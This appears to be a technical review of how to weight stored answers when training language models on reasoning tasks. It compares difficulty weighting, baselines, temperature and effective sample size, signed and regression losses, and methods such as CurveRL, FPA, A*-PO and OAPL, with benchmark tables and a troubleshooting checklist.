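CurveRL sets the factor by comparing a prompt's pass rate with those of other recent prompts. The factor is f(p)/F(p), where F(p) is the share of recent prompts with a pass rate of p or lower and f(p) is the density of prompts near p. It is large when few prompts have pass rates as low as p, and when many have pass rates close to p. If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then F(p) = p and f(p) = 1, so the factor is 1/p and the method reduces to maximum likelihood.

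If every prompt resembles one of the two in the running example, and the factors are scaled so that hard prompts get 1, then easy prompts get a factor equal to their share of the prompts. When 90% of the prompts are hard, a hard prompt's factor is ten times an easy one's, but when 10% are hard, the ratio is only 1.1. Maximum likelihood would give a ratio of nine in both cases. Sun and colleagues want the weights to adapt in this way as the model improves, but the same adaptation gives little extra weight to a few hard prompts in a mostly easy dataset.

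They compared three methods in the same training loop, with eight samples per prompt, changing only the weighting rule. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| Training | 1.7B, one attempt | 1.7B, any of 64 | 4B, one attempt | 4B, any of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
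| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

This is the cleanest comparison of weightings here. Favouring hard prompts raised the chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts by several percentage points, and single-attempt accuracy by about one. CurveRL's single-attempt lead over MaxRL is too small to mean much. Both models tested were base models, so the results also fit Heckel and colleagues' finding that favouring hard prompts helps models that start with low accuracy.

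Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *F-GRPO* when they multiplied GRPO's advantages by a power of 1 − p. With a 7-billion-parameter model and eight samples per prompt, the share of mathematics problems solved in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, and single-attempt accuracy did not fall. When the power is 1, the overall factor is √((1 − p)/p). When Heckel and colleagues tried that factor on their puzzles, it did worse than their other weightings that favoured hard prompts.

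### Weighting demonstrations by 1 − p

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) applies difficulty weights to ordinary supervised training. Each question comes with one worked solution from a much larger model. Before each update, the model being trained attempts the question twice, and the method multiplies the loss on the worked solution by the share of attempts that failed. The attempts only set this weight, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The easy prompt would get a weight of 0 in 81% of cases, and the hard prompt would get a weight of 1 in 81% of cases.

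If the worked solution were the only correct response, unweighted training would be exactly maximum likelihood, and the hard-to-easy ratio of update sizes would be nine to one. Multiplying by 1 − p would raise the ratio to 81 to one. In practice a question has many correct responses, so these ratios are only a rough guide to how strongly the method favours hard questions.

Wen and colleagues trained models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Accuracy on two of the tests, in per cent, was:

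| Model and test | Untrained | Unweighted | Weighted by 1 − p | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, MATH-500 | 22.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| 0.6B, GPQA Diamond | 14.1 | 15.7 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| 1.7B, MATH-500 | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| 1.7B, GPQA Diamond | 25.8 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 28.8 |

Unweighted training made the larger of these models worse, and weighting did little more than prevent that. Part of the benefit may come from not training the model to imitate another model's solutions to questions it can already answer. Wen and colleagues report that random weights and a simple cut-off did less well, so training less doesn't explain all of the benefit. GRPO did better in all four comparisons, but it used eight attempts per question, and the weighted method did better on some of the competition tests.

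### Reasons not to favour hard prompts

An accepted answer is more likely to be wrong when the prompt is hard. Suppose the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers. Then 0.2% of the accepted answers are wrong on the easy prompt, 15% on the hard prompt, and 66% on a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.01. If the engineer keeps every accepted answer to the two example prompts, about 2% of the data will be wrong. Giving the two prompts equal total weight raises the wrong share to nearly 8%. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions cause the same problem even when the checker works perfectly.

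Mislabelled prompts are worse, because they look hard. Suppose the model knows the answer to a question, but the answer key is wrong and the model's answers match the key only 2% of the time. In the toy model, maximising the average pass rate gives this prompt an update of size 0.02, compared with 0.09 for a correctly labelled easy prompt. Maximum likelihood gives it an update of size 0.98, compared with 0.10 for the easy prompt, and that update trains the model toward the wrong answer.

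Such errors are fairly common. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It also describes a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. But it reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. That model was trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, so the result doesn't show how well training tolerates errors when the factor grows as the pass rate falls.

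Average accuracy may also be what the user wants. Suppose an update raises the hard prompt's pass rate from 0.10 to 0.15 and lowers the easy prompt's from 0.90 to 0.65. The average of log p goes up, but the average pass rate falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Someone who asks each question once and can't check the answer is worse off. The loss on the easy prompt would barely affect someone who can run 64 attempts through a reliable checker, because at least one attempt would still almost always succeed.

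Gao, Kim and colleagues, in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, found that prompts of medium difficulty, with a pass rate near one half, gave the most improvement per sample. This is a reason to draw more samples for those prompts, which can be done without giving success on them more weight.

### From an objective to a baseline

Sun and colleagues conclude that the best weighting depends on how much one values improvement on each prompt. An engineer should therefore choose the objective across prompts first, then find the baseline that produces it.

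For exponential weights, the second step is simple, because subtracting a baseline b(x) turns the constant factor of raw weights into one proportional to exp(−b(x)/β). To get a factor proportional to k(p), use

b(x) = −β log k(p(x))

| Aim | Quantity averaged over prompts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on one attempt | p | None |
| At least one success in many attempts | log p | β log p |
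| A compromise between these two | log of the mean of exp(r/β) | Log-mean-exp |
| Raising the lowest pass rates | −exp(−p/β) | Mean reward |

Using β log p as the baseline divides each prompt's raw weights by its pass rate. The log-mean-exp baseline corresponds to a family of objectives that Sun and colleagues discuss. These objectives approach the average pass rate when β is large and maximum likelihood when β is small. For the example prompts, this baseline's hard-to-easy ratio of factors is 4.1 at β = 0.5 and can't exceed nine. Subtracting the mean reward instead gives a ratio with no such limit. It reaches about 3,000 at β = 0.1, which is larger than most engineers would want.

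These correspondences hold only for the first step on fresh samples. In later steps on the same samples, the easy prompt has the larger total weight if there is no baseline, so an engineer who wants the highest average pass rate should take few steps per batch or correct part of that imbalance. With the baseline β log p, the hard prompt's total weight in those later steps is 2.2 times the easy prompt's.

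The best objective to train on may also differ from the one the engineer cares about. In Tajwar and colleagues' long GSM8K run, maximising log p eventually gave higher single-attempt accuracy than maximising the average pass rate. An engineer can try two baselines and keep the one that scores higher on the stated objective on held-out prompts.

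## Setting the temperature and handling groups with no contrast

The temperature β controls how many of the stored answers the model effectively learns from. When β is too large, wrong answers keep most of the weight on a hard prompt, so training changes the model little. When β is too small, one or two correct answers get nearly all the weight, and the model may memorise them.

Changing β doesn't help when every answer in a group earns the same reward. Exponential weights are always positive, so the model trains on these answers even when they are all wrong.

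### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how many answers share the weight:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Ten equal weights give an ESS of 10. If one of the ten is far larger than the rest, the ESS is close to 1. Subtracting a baseline multiplies all of a group's weights by the same number, so it doesn't change the group's ESS. At β = 0.5, the hard prompt has one weight of 7.39 and nine weights of 1, so its ESS is 16.39²/63.6, or 4.2.

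| β | ESS, easy prompt | ESS, hard prompt | Hard prompt's weight on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 85% |
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.04% |

Improving one of the last two columns worsens the other. Any weight taken from the wrong answers goes to the only correct one, and at low temperatures the ESS equals the number of correct answers.

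If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no weight in a group is more than t = exp(1/β) times another, so the ESS is at least 4t/(1 + t)² of the group size. At β = 0.5, this floor is 42%. The ESS reaches it at a pass rate of 0.12, so the hard prompt is close to the worst case. To guarantee an ESS of 30%, β must be at least 0.41, and to guarantee 50%, it must be at least 0.57. For rewards on a scale from 0 to 10, these temperatures would be ten times as large.

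No experiment seems to have established how large the ESS must be, as a share of the dataset, to train a language model. An astronomy paper, *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026), softens its weights by raising them to a power α, chosen so that the ESS is 30% of the test set. For exponential weights, raising them to α is the same as replacing β with β/α. The astronomers used the weights to estimate accuracy rather than to train a model, so 30% is only a reasonable starting point. An engineer can compute the ESS at each temperature from the stored rewards before training, then compare, on held-out prompts, two or three temperatures that keep the ESS high enough.

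### When a few answers take all the weight

The ESS of the whole dataset depends on the baseline as well as on β. For the twenty answers to the two example prompts it is:

| β | Raw weights | Mean-centred | Log-mean-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

With mean-centring at β = 0.1, the bias reverses to favour hard prompts, and the one correct answer to the hard prompt carries 99.7% of the total weight. The other nineteen answers share the remaining 0.3%, so they have almost no effect on training.

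Raw weights look acceptable by this measure, but nine of their ten effective answers come from the easy prompt. It therefore helps to compute a second ESS from each prompt's total weight, which for raw weights at β = 0.1 is 1.2 prompts out of 2.

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to prompts in online training. They argue that favouring hard prompts can make each update more informative, but leaves fewer prompts to average over. On competitive programming problems, the best results came from weights that peaked at pass rates between 0.3 and 0.5. The pool of hard prompts shrinks as the model improves, so they favour hard prompts early in training and shift toward medium ones later.

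When one answer dominates, the model can lower its loss by memorizing it word for word, which leaves almost no probability for other correct solutions. This is consistent with Arzhantsev and colleagues' runs at this temperature, in which Qwen's outputs lost nearly all their variety.

Sakhi and colleagues varied the temperature β, but used a different loss that fits log-probabilities to advantages by regression. They trained Qwen3-8B with four answers per prompt at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Small values of β made entropy collapse and accuracy fall with the log-mean-exp baseline. The gentler Lambert target remained stable at all three values.

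The simplest remedy is a larger β, with more rounds to make up for the smaller steps. Two exact rounds at β = 0.5 have the same target as one at β = 0.25, but on the hard prompt their effective sample sizes are 4.2 and about 6.0, compared with 1.4 for the single round.

More samples also help, since the ESS grows in proportion to group size. Forty answers with four correct would have an ESS of 4 at β = 0.1 and 17 at β = 0.5. Training for fewer epochs doesn't change the weights, but it gives the model less time to memorise the heavily weighted answers. This is the easiest thing to try if sampling is over and the training file is fixed.

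### Capping the weights

A cap replaces every weight above a set limit with the limit. Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05 and a cap of 20 in all their robot experiments, instead of adjusting β during training as Peters and Schaal had done. In the running example with mean-centring at β = 0.1, a cap of 20 cuts the hard success's share of the weight from 99.7% to 42% and raises the ESS from 1.0 to 4.9.

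Copying both robot settings, β = 0.05 and a weight cap of 20, to a checker that returns 1 or 0 would be a mistake. At this β, any advantage above 0.15 reaches the cap. The hard prompt's one correct answer then gets a weight of 20, while the easy prompt's nine correct answers get 7.39 each. The easy prompt's total weight is about three times the hard prompt's, so the cap brings back the bias that centring was supposed to remove. If many answers reach the cap, β is too small for the scale of the rewards.

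*Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robot garment-folding competition, limits the exponent to between −2 and 2, so no example counts more than 55 times as much as another. It also samples each example with probability proportional to its weight instead of weighting the loss. The expected update is the same, but low-weight examples take up less of each batch. Sampling doesn't raise a low ESS, though. Without the limit on the exponent, mean-centring at β = 0.1 would fill 99.7% of the places with copies of one answer.

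A cap can also weaken the weighting too much. *ARM* (2026), another robotics paper, replaces the exponential with a linear map from scores to weights, which run from 0 at two standard deviations below the batch mean to 1 at two above. Applied to the advantages of the twenty example answers, this gives the hard success a weight of 1 and each hard failure 0.42, so the hard prompt's target pass rate would be only 0.21.

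### When every answer earns the same reward

If all ten answers to a prompt are wrong, every advantage is 0 and every weight is 1, so the weighted loss treats the ten failures as ordinary training examples. If the model's true pass rate is 0.1, fitting these answers perfectly would lower it to zero. An all-correct group also gets weights of 1, so the model copies its existing answers to a prompt it has probably solved.

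*SHIFT* (2026), a paper on video generation, uses an approximation that shows where the copying comes from:

exp(A/β) ≈ 1 + A/β

The constant 1 gives plain supervised training on the model's own samples, and only the second term depends on how good those samples are. In a group with no contrast, the second term is zero and only the supervised training remains. *SHIFT* drops the constant because its loss already includes supervised training on real videos. The weight is then the advantage itself, which is negative for below-average samples.

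GRPO has no such constant, so groups with equal rewards contribute no gradient. These groups can make up much of the data. On Chaudhry's mixed prompts, with eight answers per group, 26–29% of GRPO's groups had no contrast in the first 25 steps and 61–70% had none in the last 25. At the later rate, mean-centred exponential weights at β = 0.5 would put about half or more of the total weight on copying answers from these groups.

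The obvious fix is to drop groups with no contrast. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this in online training and draws new problems until the batch is full again. If 65% of groups have no contrast, filling a batch takes nearly three times as much sampling. Dropping them from a fixed file requires no extra sampling but makes the file smaller.

Dropping all-wrong groups also introduces a bias, because the remaining groups overstate the model's pass rate. In the earlier example, the model can't tell apart a large set of prompts, each with a pass rate of 0.1 and ten answers. With mean-centring at β = 0.5, dropping the all-wrong groups raises the learned pass rate from 0.40 to 0.55, past the exact target of 0.45. This has about the same effect as lowering the temperature β to 0.42, so an engineer who drops these groups may want a slightly larger β.

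Another fix is to keep the groups but limit their weight, and a third is to keep only answers with positive advantages. The table adds an all-wrong and an all-correct prompt to the two in the running example and shows each prompt's share of the total weight, with mean-centring at β = 0.5:

| Rule | Easy | Hard | All wrong | All correct | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 25% | 30% | 22% | 22% | Nothing |
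| Give groups with no contrast a tenth of their weight | 42% | 50% | 4% | 4% | Most of the pull toward existing behaviour on those prompts |
| Drop groups with no contrast | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0% | All of that pull, and the evidence that some prompts are very hard |
| Positive advantages, exponential weights | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0% | The same groups, and every wrong answer |
| Positive advantages, weight equal to the advantage | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | The same groups, and every wrong answer |

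The engineer can drop groups in which every answer is wrong, since copying failures has little benefit, and try extra samples or hints on those prompts instead. For groups in which every answer is right, a small weight is safer than none, because Guo and colleagues found, by removing solved prompts, that they help the model keep what it knows.

Using an all-wrong group to teach the model what not to write requires negative weights, which helped in Heckel and colleagues' puzzle experiments.

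### Training only on positive advantages

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) bases its method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL), on the third fix. A-LoL works on existing datasets with as few as one response per prompt, where there is no group mean to subtract. It first fine-tunes a model on the data and freezes it as a reference, then trains a small network on top of the reference to predict the expected reward for each prompt. A-LoL subtracts this prediction from the reward of each stored response, discards responses with negative advantages, and multiplies the log-likelihood of the rest by the advantage. The full version also multiplies by the clipped ratio of the current model's probability to the reference's, and a reference-free version omits this ratio.

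With rewards of 1 or 0 and accurate predictions, weighting by positive advantages gives each prompt a total weight of p(1 − p). This is zero for groups with no contrast and equal for the two example prompts. Within a prompt, only correct answers remain, all with the same weight, so the target is the same as in filtered fine-tuning. A-LoL also samples responses in proportion to their advantages. If the code follows the published pseudocode, it applies the advantage twice, and the hard prompt would count nine times as much as the easy one.

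Baheti and colleagues tested A-LoL on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and three runs per method. A-LoL discarded about a third of the responses, even though people had marked all of them as the better of two. The discards seem well chosen. Of the 50 responses with the lowest advantages, 26 were unsafe and none was of high quality. A separate reward model gave these average scores:

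| Method | Reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted by raw reward | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| A-LoL, reference-free | 56.4 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |

The reference-free version is closest to the methods in this report. Its 1.6-point lead over raw reward weights comes from the baseline and the filter together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. In a separate test, full A-LoL did better without negative-advantage responses than with them. DPO scored highest but produced longer and less varied responses. Human judges slightly preferred the best A-LoL versions, but the sample had only about 180 comparisons per method.

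The filter helped more when the data were poor. Baheti and colleagues trained a small chat model on 87,000 downvoted Reddit replies, with a reward that added five scores for qualities such as fluency and safety. The starting model scored 2.87, and training with raw reward weights raised this to 2.93. A-LoL discarded 48% of the replies and reached 3.14, about the same as its 3.15 with upvoted replies.

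Chaudhry reviews two later studies, both from 2025, that applied this idea to reasoning. Wei Xiong and colleagues found that training only on correct, freshly sampled answers is competitive with GRPO, and that GRPO gets most of its advantage from discarding groups in which every answer is wrong. Xinyu Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcing correct answers alone raises single-attempt accuracy but lowers the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

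Decugis and colleagues' explanation is that correct answers to a problem tend to resemble one another, so strengthening them without weakening the wrong ones concentrates the model on a narrow set of responses. When they reduced the weight of failures in online training, entropy fell rapidly. They recommend favouring successes only while the pass rate is low. Chaudhry's results suggest that positive-only training may not cause all the lost variety, because GRPO didn't raise the share of problems solved within 64 attempts above the base model's 98% either.

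### When poor data hold the policy back

Even a small positive weight on a wrong program trains the model to produce that program. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe such weights as a way to keep using negative examples.

*CAWR* (Hu, 2025) studies this problem in robot control and calls it over-conservatism. When most of the stored actions are poor, AWR stays too close to them. The paper attributes this to the proportion of poor actions and the sensitivity of the loss to them. Robot policies are usually trained to minimise a weighted squared error, so an action far from the good ones has an especially large effect. If a good action is 1 and a poor one is 0, the hard prompt's weights would train the robot to output their weighted average, 0.45, which may be worse than either.

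A language model chooses between texts, so it doesn't average them in this way. But the log-likelihood has a related weakness, because the loss on a stored wrong answer grows without limit as the model makes that answer less likely.

CAWR replaces the squared error with losses that flatten out for distant actions, and samples actions with high advantages more often. On data from a mediocre one-legged hopping robot, ordinary AWR with a learned value function scored 59, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The flattest loss raised this to 76, and using one of the sampling rules with the original loss raised it to 84. Some combinations of the two changes did much worse, scoring as low as 30.

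In the full comparison, the gains were largest on mixed data. With an equal mix of mediocre and expert data, the score for a simulated running robot rose from 63 to 93. With expert data alone, it fell from 94 to 91. Each score is the best reached at any point in training, which favours methods with unstable results.

Part of CAWR's gain may come from a lower effective temperature. CAWR uses the same exponential to choose examples and to weight their loss, so each action's advantage counts twice. Apart from the cap, this has the same effect as halving the temperature. The comparison with AWR would be more convincing if Hu had also tuned AWR's temperature. For language models, it makes sense to check how much weight wrong answers hold before concluding that β needs to be larger.

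### A checklist

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many groups have an ESS below about 30% | β is too small for the number of samples | Raise β or draw more samples |
| A few prompts hold most of the total weight | Mean-centring at a low temperature | Use the log-mean-exp baseline, raise β or cap the weights |
| Many weights sit at the cap | β is too small for the scale of the rewards | Raise β or rescale the rewards |
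| The model repeats stored answers word for word, and held-out accuracy falls | It has memorised a few heavily weighted answers | Train for fewer epochs, raise β or collect more correct answers |
| Single-attempt accuracy rises, but success within many attempts falls | Sharp weights, or training on correct answers only | Raise β, keep some weight on other answers or sample afresh |
| Pass rates on hard prompts barely move | Wrong answers hold most of the weight | Lower β if the ESS allows it, or keep only positive advantages |
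| Failures from all-wrong groups become more common | Those answers have a weight of 1 | Drop the groups, then try more samples or hints |
| Accuracy falls on prompts that the model used to solve | Solved prompts have too little weight | Restore some all-correct groups at a low weight |

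## Signed advantages, regression losses and how the methods compare

With exponential weights, the model imitates wrong answers less than right ones, but it never learns to avoid them. Two other kinds of loss use the same stored answers and do make wrong answers less likely. A signed loss uses the advantage itself as the weight, which is negative for below-average answers. A regression loss gives each stored answer a target for how much more or less likely it should become, and penalises the squared distance from that target.

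### Signed weights have no stopping point

The simplest signed loss multiplies each response's log-probability by its reward minus the group mean. On the hard prompt, the correct answer has a weight of 0.9 and each wrong answer has a weight of −0.1. In the toy model with one parameter for the log-odds of success, the average push on the hard prompt is

0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × (−0.1) × (−p) = 0.09

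whatever the current pass rate p is. The easy prompt also gives 0.09. The two prompts therefore get equal pushes at every step, with no bias toward the easy one, but the push never fades. Exponential weights stop raising the hard prompt's pass rate at 0.45. The signed loss keeps raising it, and the log-probability of each stored failure falls without limit.

That is harmless in the toy model, where less failure always means more success. In a language model, the probability taken from a wrong answer can go to any other output, and wrong solutions share many tokens with right ones. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that updates from correct and wrong answers to mathematics problems opposed each other much more strongly than updates from preferred and rejected texts in datasets of film reviews and chat replies.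 The wrong answers also had larger gradients, so they could dominate the combined update.

Online training limits how far it pushes down the probability of a wrong answer, because the answer stops appearing in the samples once the model stops writing it. Training on a stored file has no such limit, since the file contains the same failures in every epoch. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models online only to make their own wrong answers less likely. Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, then solved 94.0% of the MATH test problems in one attempt and 98.0% within 64 attempts, about the same as with GRPO.

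The baseline matters in a signed loss after the first step. Adding a constant to all the weights for a prompt adds that much plain supervised training on its stored answers, and subtracting a constant pushes the model away from all of them. If the weights are +1 and −1 with no baseline, the push on the hard prompt starts at 0.18 and rises toward 0.9 as the pass rate improves, because nine of its ten weights are negative. The push on the easy prompt falls from 0.18 toward 0.1. Leaving out the baseline therefore favours the hard prompt, the opposite of what it does with exponential weights.

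### Damping the penalty on failures

Lu and colleagues limit the damage by replacing the log-probability with a probability. They maximise the reward, +1 or −1, times the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities:

R × π(y|x)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens

Its gradient is the gradient of log π multiplied by R, 1/|y| and the geometric mean. If training halves a wrong answer's typical token probability from 0.8 to 0.4, that last factor also halves, so the penalty weakens as the answer becomes unlikely. The objective uses the geometric mean because the full probability of a 1,000-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.8 is about 10⁻⁹⁷, which would make every gradient vanish.

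Lu and colleagues trained on 14,512 correct and 15,703 wrong answers, all from groups that contained both. They removed correct answers of more than 48,000 tokens so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer long answers. Its average answer still grew by 36% on AIME 2024, from 22,535 tokens to 30,560, and by 53% on AIME 2025, from 25,993 to 39,835. Accuracy rose by 5.2 and 1.4 points, and improved most on responses longer than 32,000 tokens. The loss may encourage longer answers, because it divides by length and so gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Lu and colleagues report no run on the correct answers alone, so it is unclear how much the wrong ones contributed.

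Oh and colleagues argue that this damping comes too late, because by the time a wrong answer's weight has fallen, training has already suppressed tokens that correct answers need. When they trained with this loss, correct answers lost probability along with wrong ones, and in a long training run accuracy dropped sharply at around 14,000 steps.

Their remedy, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), computes the multiplier from a guess at the future policy. A model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. FPA continues the change in the logits since the start of training:

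future logits = current logits + λ × (current logits − starting logits)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and training has lowered the probability of one from 0.6 to 0.4. With λ = 2, its extrapolated probability is 0.12. If this token is typical of a wrong answer, the multiplier on that answer falls to 0.12 instead of 0.4, so the penalty weakens early. The gradient of log π still comes from the current model. Oh and colleagues checked the extrapolation by applying it at step 5,000 and comparing the result with the actual model at step 20,000. The KL divergence was 0.67, versus 12.69 without extrapolation.

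They then trained three models on eight stored answers to each problem in the MATH training set. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Supervised | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| Signed, current probability | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
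| Signed, FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

The signed loss beat supervised training on all three models even without FPA, by 5.5, 1.7 and 0.7 points. This is good evidence that wrong answers contain useful information. The comparison doesn't include exponential weights.

Most of FPA's benefit comes from applying it to wrong answers. Applying it only to them gave 47.9% on Qwen3-4B-Base, while applying it only to correct answers made the model collapse to 18.6%. Halving the penalty on wrong answers gave 45.1%, slightly worse than leaving the penalty unchanged. Adding an ordinary KL penalty gave an average of 48.4%, which is low mainly because of GSM8K. On the other six benchmarks, FPA led the KL penalty by only 1.4 points.

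FPA reached 73% on MATH500 in about three hours on two H200 GPUs, including sampling the data. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, took about 17 hours. On programming tasks, FPA beat the plain signed loss by 0.8 points with Qwen and 1.4 with Llama.

### Fitting a target log-ratio

Regression losses start from the tilted target. Taking the logarithm of its formula gives

β log( π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − V(x)

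where V(x) is the log-mean-exp baseline. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, with the current model in place of π*:

( β log( π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) − (r(x,y) − V(x)) )²

On the hard prompt at β = 0.5, V is 0.247. The target probability is 4.5 times the old probability for a correct answer and 0.61 times for a wrong one. If a wrong answer's probability falls below its target, the loss pushes it back up, so its log-probability can't fall without limit.

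The loss is zero at π* whatever distribution the training responses come from, so removing duplicates doesn't change the target as long as the engineer computes V first. But computing the loss requires the probability that μ assigned to each response, which isn't available for a file of human solutions.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced this form of regression for reasoning under the name A*-PO. The method first samples eight responses per prompt offline from the starting model to estimate V, then trains online with one fresh response per prompt. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 57.8%, 66.2% and 76.2%, compared with 58.0%, 66.0% and 73.2% for GRPO. Training took about half as long as with GRPO. Removing prompts that got no correct answer in the first stage cut training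 time by another 28% without hurting accuracy.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAPL, which uses the loss on stale data. OAPL trains for many updates on responses from a frozen copy of the model, then refreshes the copy and discards the old data. On three mathematics competitions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL, with the copy refreshed every 50 updates, did better than one trained with GRPO on data at most one update old. Its outputs also stayed more varied.

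For programming, Ritter and colleagues used only two rounds of stored data, the first lasting about 400 updates. Their 14-billion-parameter OAPL model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 samples, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. The comparison slightly favors OAPL, because they reported the best of four checkpoints on the test benchmark and couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%.

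Offline regression doesn't always beat the plain signed loss. In Oh and colleagues' tests, an offline version of A*-PO averaged 44.8%, 46.0% and 29.6% on the three models. The signed loss scored higher on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama.

Both A*-PO and OAPL use two temperatures, a high one to compute V and a low one in front of the log-ratio. Brantley and colleagues set them to 0.5 and 0.001. On the hard prompt, the target change in log-probability is then 753 for a correct answer and −247 for a wrong one. A 1,000-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.8 has a log-probability of −223, so it can't rise by 753. A wrong answer would have to become about 10¹⁰⁷ times less likely to reach its target. At such a low temperature, the targets where the regression would stop are so far away that it is close to a signed loss.

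Estimating V is difficult when a few rare responses have very high rewards. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that estimating V would take about 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards were normally distributed and β = 0.1. The paper avoids the problem by replacing each reward with the fraction of the starting model's responses that score no higher. These fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V has an exact formula. On LeetCode programming problems, this method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO raised it to 30.2%, and supervised training on correct answers lowered it to 18.8%.

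Ranks suit graded rewards, such as the share of tests passed. With a reward of 1 or 0, a wrong answer to the hard prompt would have a rank of 0.9, because nine in ten responses score no higher, and a correct answer would have a rank of 1. At β = 0.5, the odds of success would rise by a factor of 1.22 on the hard prompt and 6.05 on the easy one.

### Why a baseline changes the regression target

Sakhi and colleagues work out what the regression converges to for any choice of advantage A, not just r − V. Write ρ for the ratio π/μ of a response's new probability to its old one. Expanding the square shows that minimising the loss is the same as maximising the average over μ of

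A log π − (β/2)(log ρ)²

The new probabilities must sum to 1, so the average of ρ under μ must also be 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier τ for this condition and setting the derivative to zero gives

log ρ + τρ = A/β

If τ is zero, ρ = exp(A/β), the tilted target. If τ is positive, every ratio is smaller than exp(A/β), and the largest ratios shrink the most. The solution then involves the Lambert W function, the inverse of z·exp(z), so Sakhi and colleagues call it a Lambert target. If τ is negative, every ratio is larger than exp(A/β).

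The sign of τ depends on the average of exp(A/β) under μ. This average is the sum of the probabilities the responses would have if each reached its target. If the sum is greater than 1, the responses must fall short of their targets, and τ is positive. If it is less than 1, some must overshoot, and τ is negative.

A per-prompt baseline multiplies this sum by a constant. Weighted log-likelihood divides the constant out, because it fits only the proportions between weights. The regression fits each target separately, so the constant changes the result. With exact averages at β = 0.5, the target pass rates are:

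| Subtracted from the reward | Regression, easy | Regression, hard | Exponential weights, easy | Exponential weights, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.956 | 0.29 | 0.985 | 0.45 |
| Mean reward | 0.984 | 0.35 | 0.985 | 0.45 |
| Log-mean-exp | 0.985 | 0.45 | 0.985 | 0.45 |
| Mean reward minus β | 0.968 | 0.20 | 0.985 | 0.45 |

The log-mean-exp baseline makes the sum exactly 1 only when the baseline is computed from unlimited samples. With a finite group, the sum is 1 within that group, but the same response can appear in many groups and have a different target in each. The loss fits the average of those targets. The exponential of an average is smaller than the average of the exponentials, so the sum falls below 1. On the hard prompt with groups of ten, the sum is 0.95 at β = 0.5 and 0.59 at β = 0.1.

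The model must put the missing probability somewhere, and because the penalty grows only with the square of a logarithm, putting it all on one response can incur a smaller penalty than spreading it out. Suppose the correct answers to the hard prompt are 100 equally likely texts. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about a third smaller if one of them gets all the missing probability than if all 100 share it. The model can lose variety this way. Sakhi and colleagues call the regime with negative τ unstable, because small errors in the advantage can also cause large changes in the target.

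At very low temperatures, the advantages become lopsided. With one success in a group of four and β = 0.001, the log-mean-exp baseline is 0.9986. The correct answer's advantage is 0.0014 and each wrong answer's is −0.9986, so nearly all of the training goes into making wrong answers less likely.

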